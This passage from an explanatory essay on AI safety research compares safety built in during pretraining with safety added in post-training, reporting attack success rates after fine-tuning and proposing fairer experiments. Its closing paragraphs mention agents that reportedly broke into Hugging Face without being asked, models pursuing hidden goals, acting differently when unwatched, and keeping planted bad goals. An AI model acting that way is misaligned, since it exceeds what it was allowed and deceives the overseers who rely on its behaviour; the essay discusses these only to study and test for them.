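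The student writes the reply, so the teacher corrects the mistakes the student makes. A student that learned from replies written by the teacher lost about as much of its safety after fine-tuning as a model with ordinary post-training. So did a student whose teacher had only ordinary safety post-training.

The successful student started from the same ordinary model of 1.7 billion weights as in the earlier table. The maths problems raised its attack success rate by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 points for ordinary safety post-training. The teacher's rate rose by 0.64 points, so the student inherited much, but not all, of the teacher's resistance.

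This makes the distinction between retrofit and design much less clear. The teacher acquired its safety in pretraining, as part of its design, while the student acquired the same property as an addition to a finished model. The student's safety was still sturdier than an ordinary retrofit, so coming late can't be the only reason ordinary post-training is weak.

The study also bears on the fear that safety work on today's models will be wasted when a new design replaces them. The researchers passed the teacher's safety to two larger Llama models, which come from a different company and cut text into tokens differently. After the maths problems, the 3-billion-weight student complied with 11.6 percent of harmful requests instead of 18.7, and the 8-billion-weight student with 11.9 percent instead of 16.7. For a model that also handles images, the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning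 was 8.8 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for ordinary safety training.

A student model can also inherit gaps in its teacher's knowledge, up to a point. Developers had filtered certain hazardous biology out of another teacher's training data. A student that learned from this teacher scored 31 percent on a test of that knowledge before harmless fine-tuning and 32 percent after it. A model whose knowledge researchers had suppressed with a standard method started lower, at 28 percent, but rose to 36 percent after fine-tuning.

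But the method compares two sets of token probabilities, and a planner like LeCun's might not produce any. The collections of rewritten text and refusals would be easier to reuse if the new system learned from text.

The results have other limits. The advantage over ordinary post-training disappeared when much of the later training material was harmful, so the method protects better against accidents than against a determined attacker. The refusal results come from only one safety-pretrained teacher, because few such models exist. That teacher is also weak, averaging 27 percent on four tests of general ability, compared with 48 percent for the ordinary model with safety post-training. On two of the tests, it did hardly better than guessing.

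The last point seems to contradict Maini and colleagues, who found no loss of ability from safety pretraining, probably because the two comparisons used different baselines. The ordinary model in Shang's comparison is SmolLM2, whose developers trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, while Sam and colleagues used 600 billion for the same safety recipe. In their runs, models that never saw the rewritten text or refusals scored about as low as those that did. So the teacher is probably weak because it had much less training, rather than because of the safety recipe. Its weakness still leaves some doubt about its safety, since a model that can barely answer exam questions may also fail at some of the harmful tasks it attempts.

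### What would settle it

Nobody has published a fair comparison at the scale of the models people use. Researchers would need to train versions of the same large model on the same amount of the same safety material, placed early in pretraining, late in pretraining or in post-training. Each version would then go through identical later training, including the long reinforcement learning that companies now use and that these small experiments left out. If the early version still held up best, timing itself would matter. If all the versions held up equally well, the quantity and content of the material would explain the results so far, and a retrofit could be as good as a safeguard designed in from the start.

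The compute required is an obstacle. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and the largest models take vastly more. Researchers could use less compute by running the comparison at several smaller sizes and checking whether the gap between starting early and starting late grows or shrinks with size. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that larger models, and models trained on more text, tend to revert further towards what they learned in pretraining. That would favour starting early, but much heavier post-training might have the opposite effect.

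Misaligned goals need different tests. A refusal test gives the model harmful requests and counts how often it complies, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, so they had no such request to refuse. A model could refuse every harmful request in a test and still pursue a goal of its own during a long task. The questions used by Tice and colleagues come closer to testing for misaligned goals, but a model can easily choose the better of two written options if it knows which answer people want. A more convincing test would give agents long tasks with real opportunities to misbehave, and check whether they act the same when nothing suggests that anyone is watching.

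Researchers could also plant a known bad goal in copies of a model, some with safety pretraining and some without, give them all the same post-training, and see which copies keep the goal. Tice and colleagues hope that a model that starts post-training with good tendencies will be less likely to pick up a bad goal and hide it, but they did not test this. They did find that the stories of good behaviour failed to prevent a related problem, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general.
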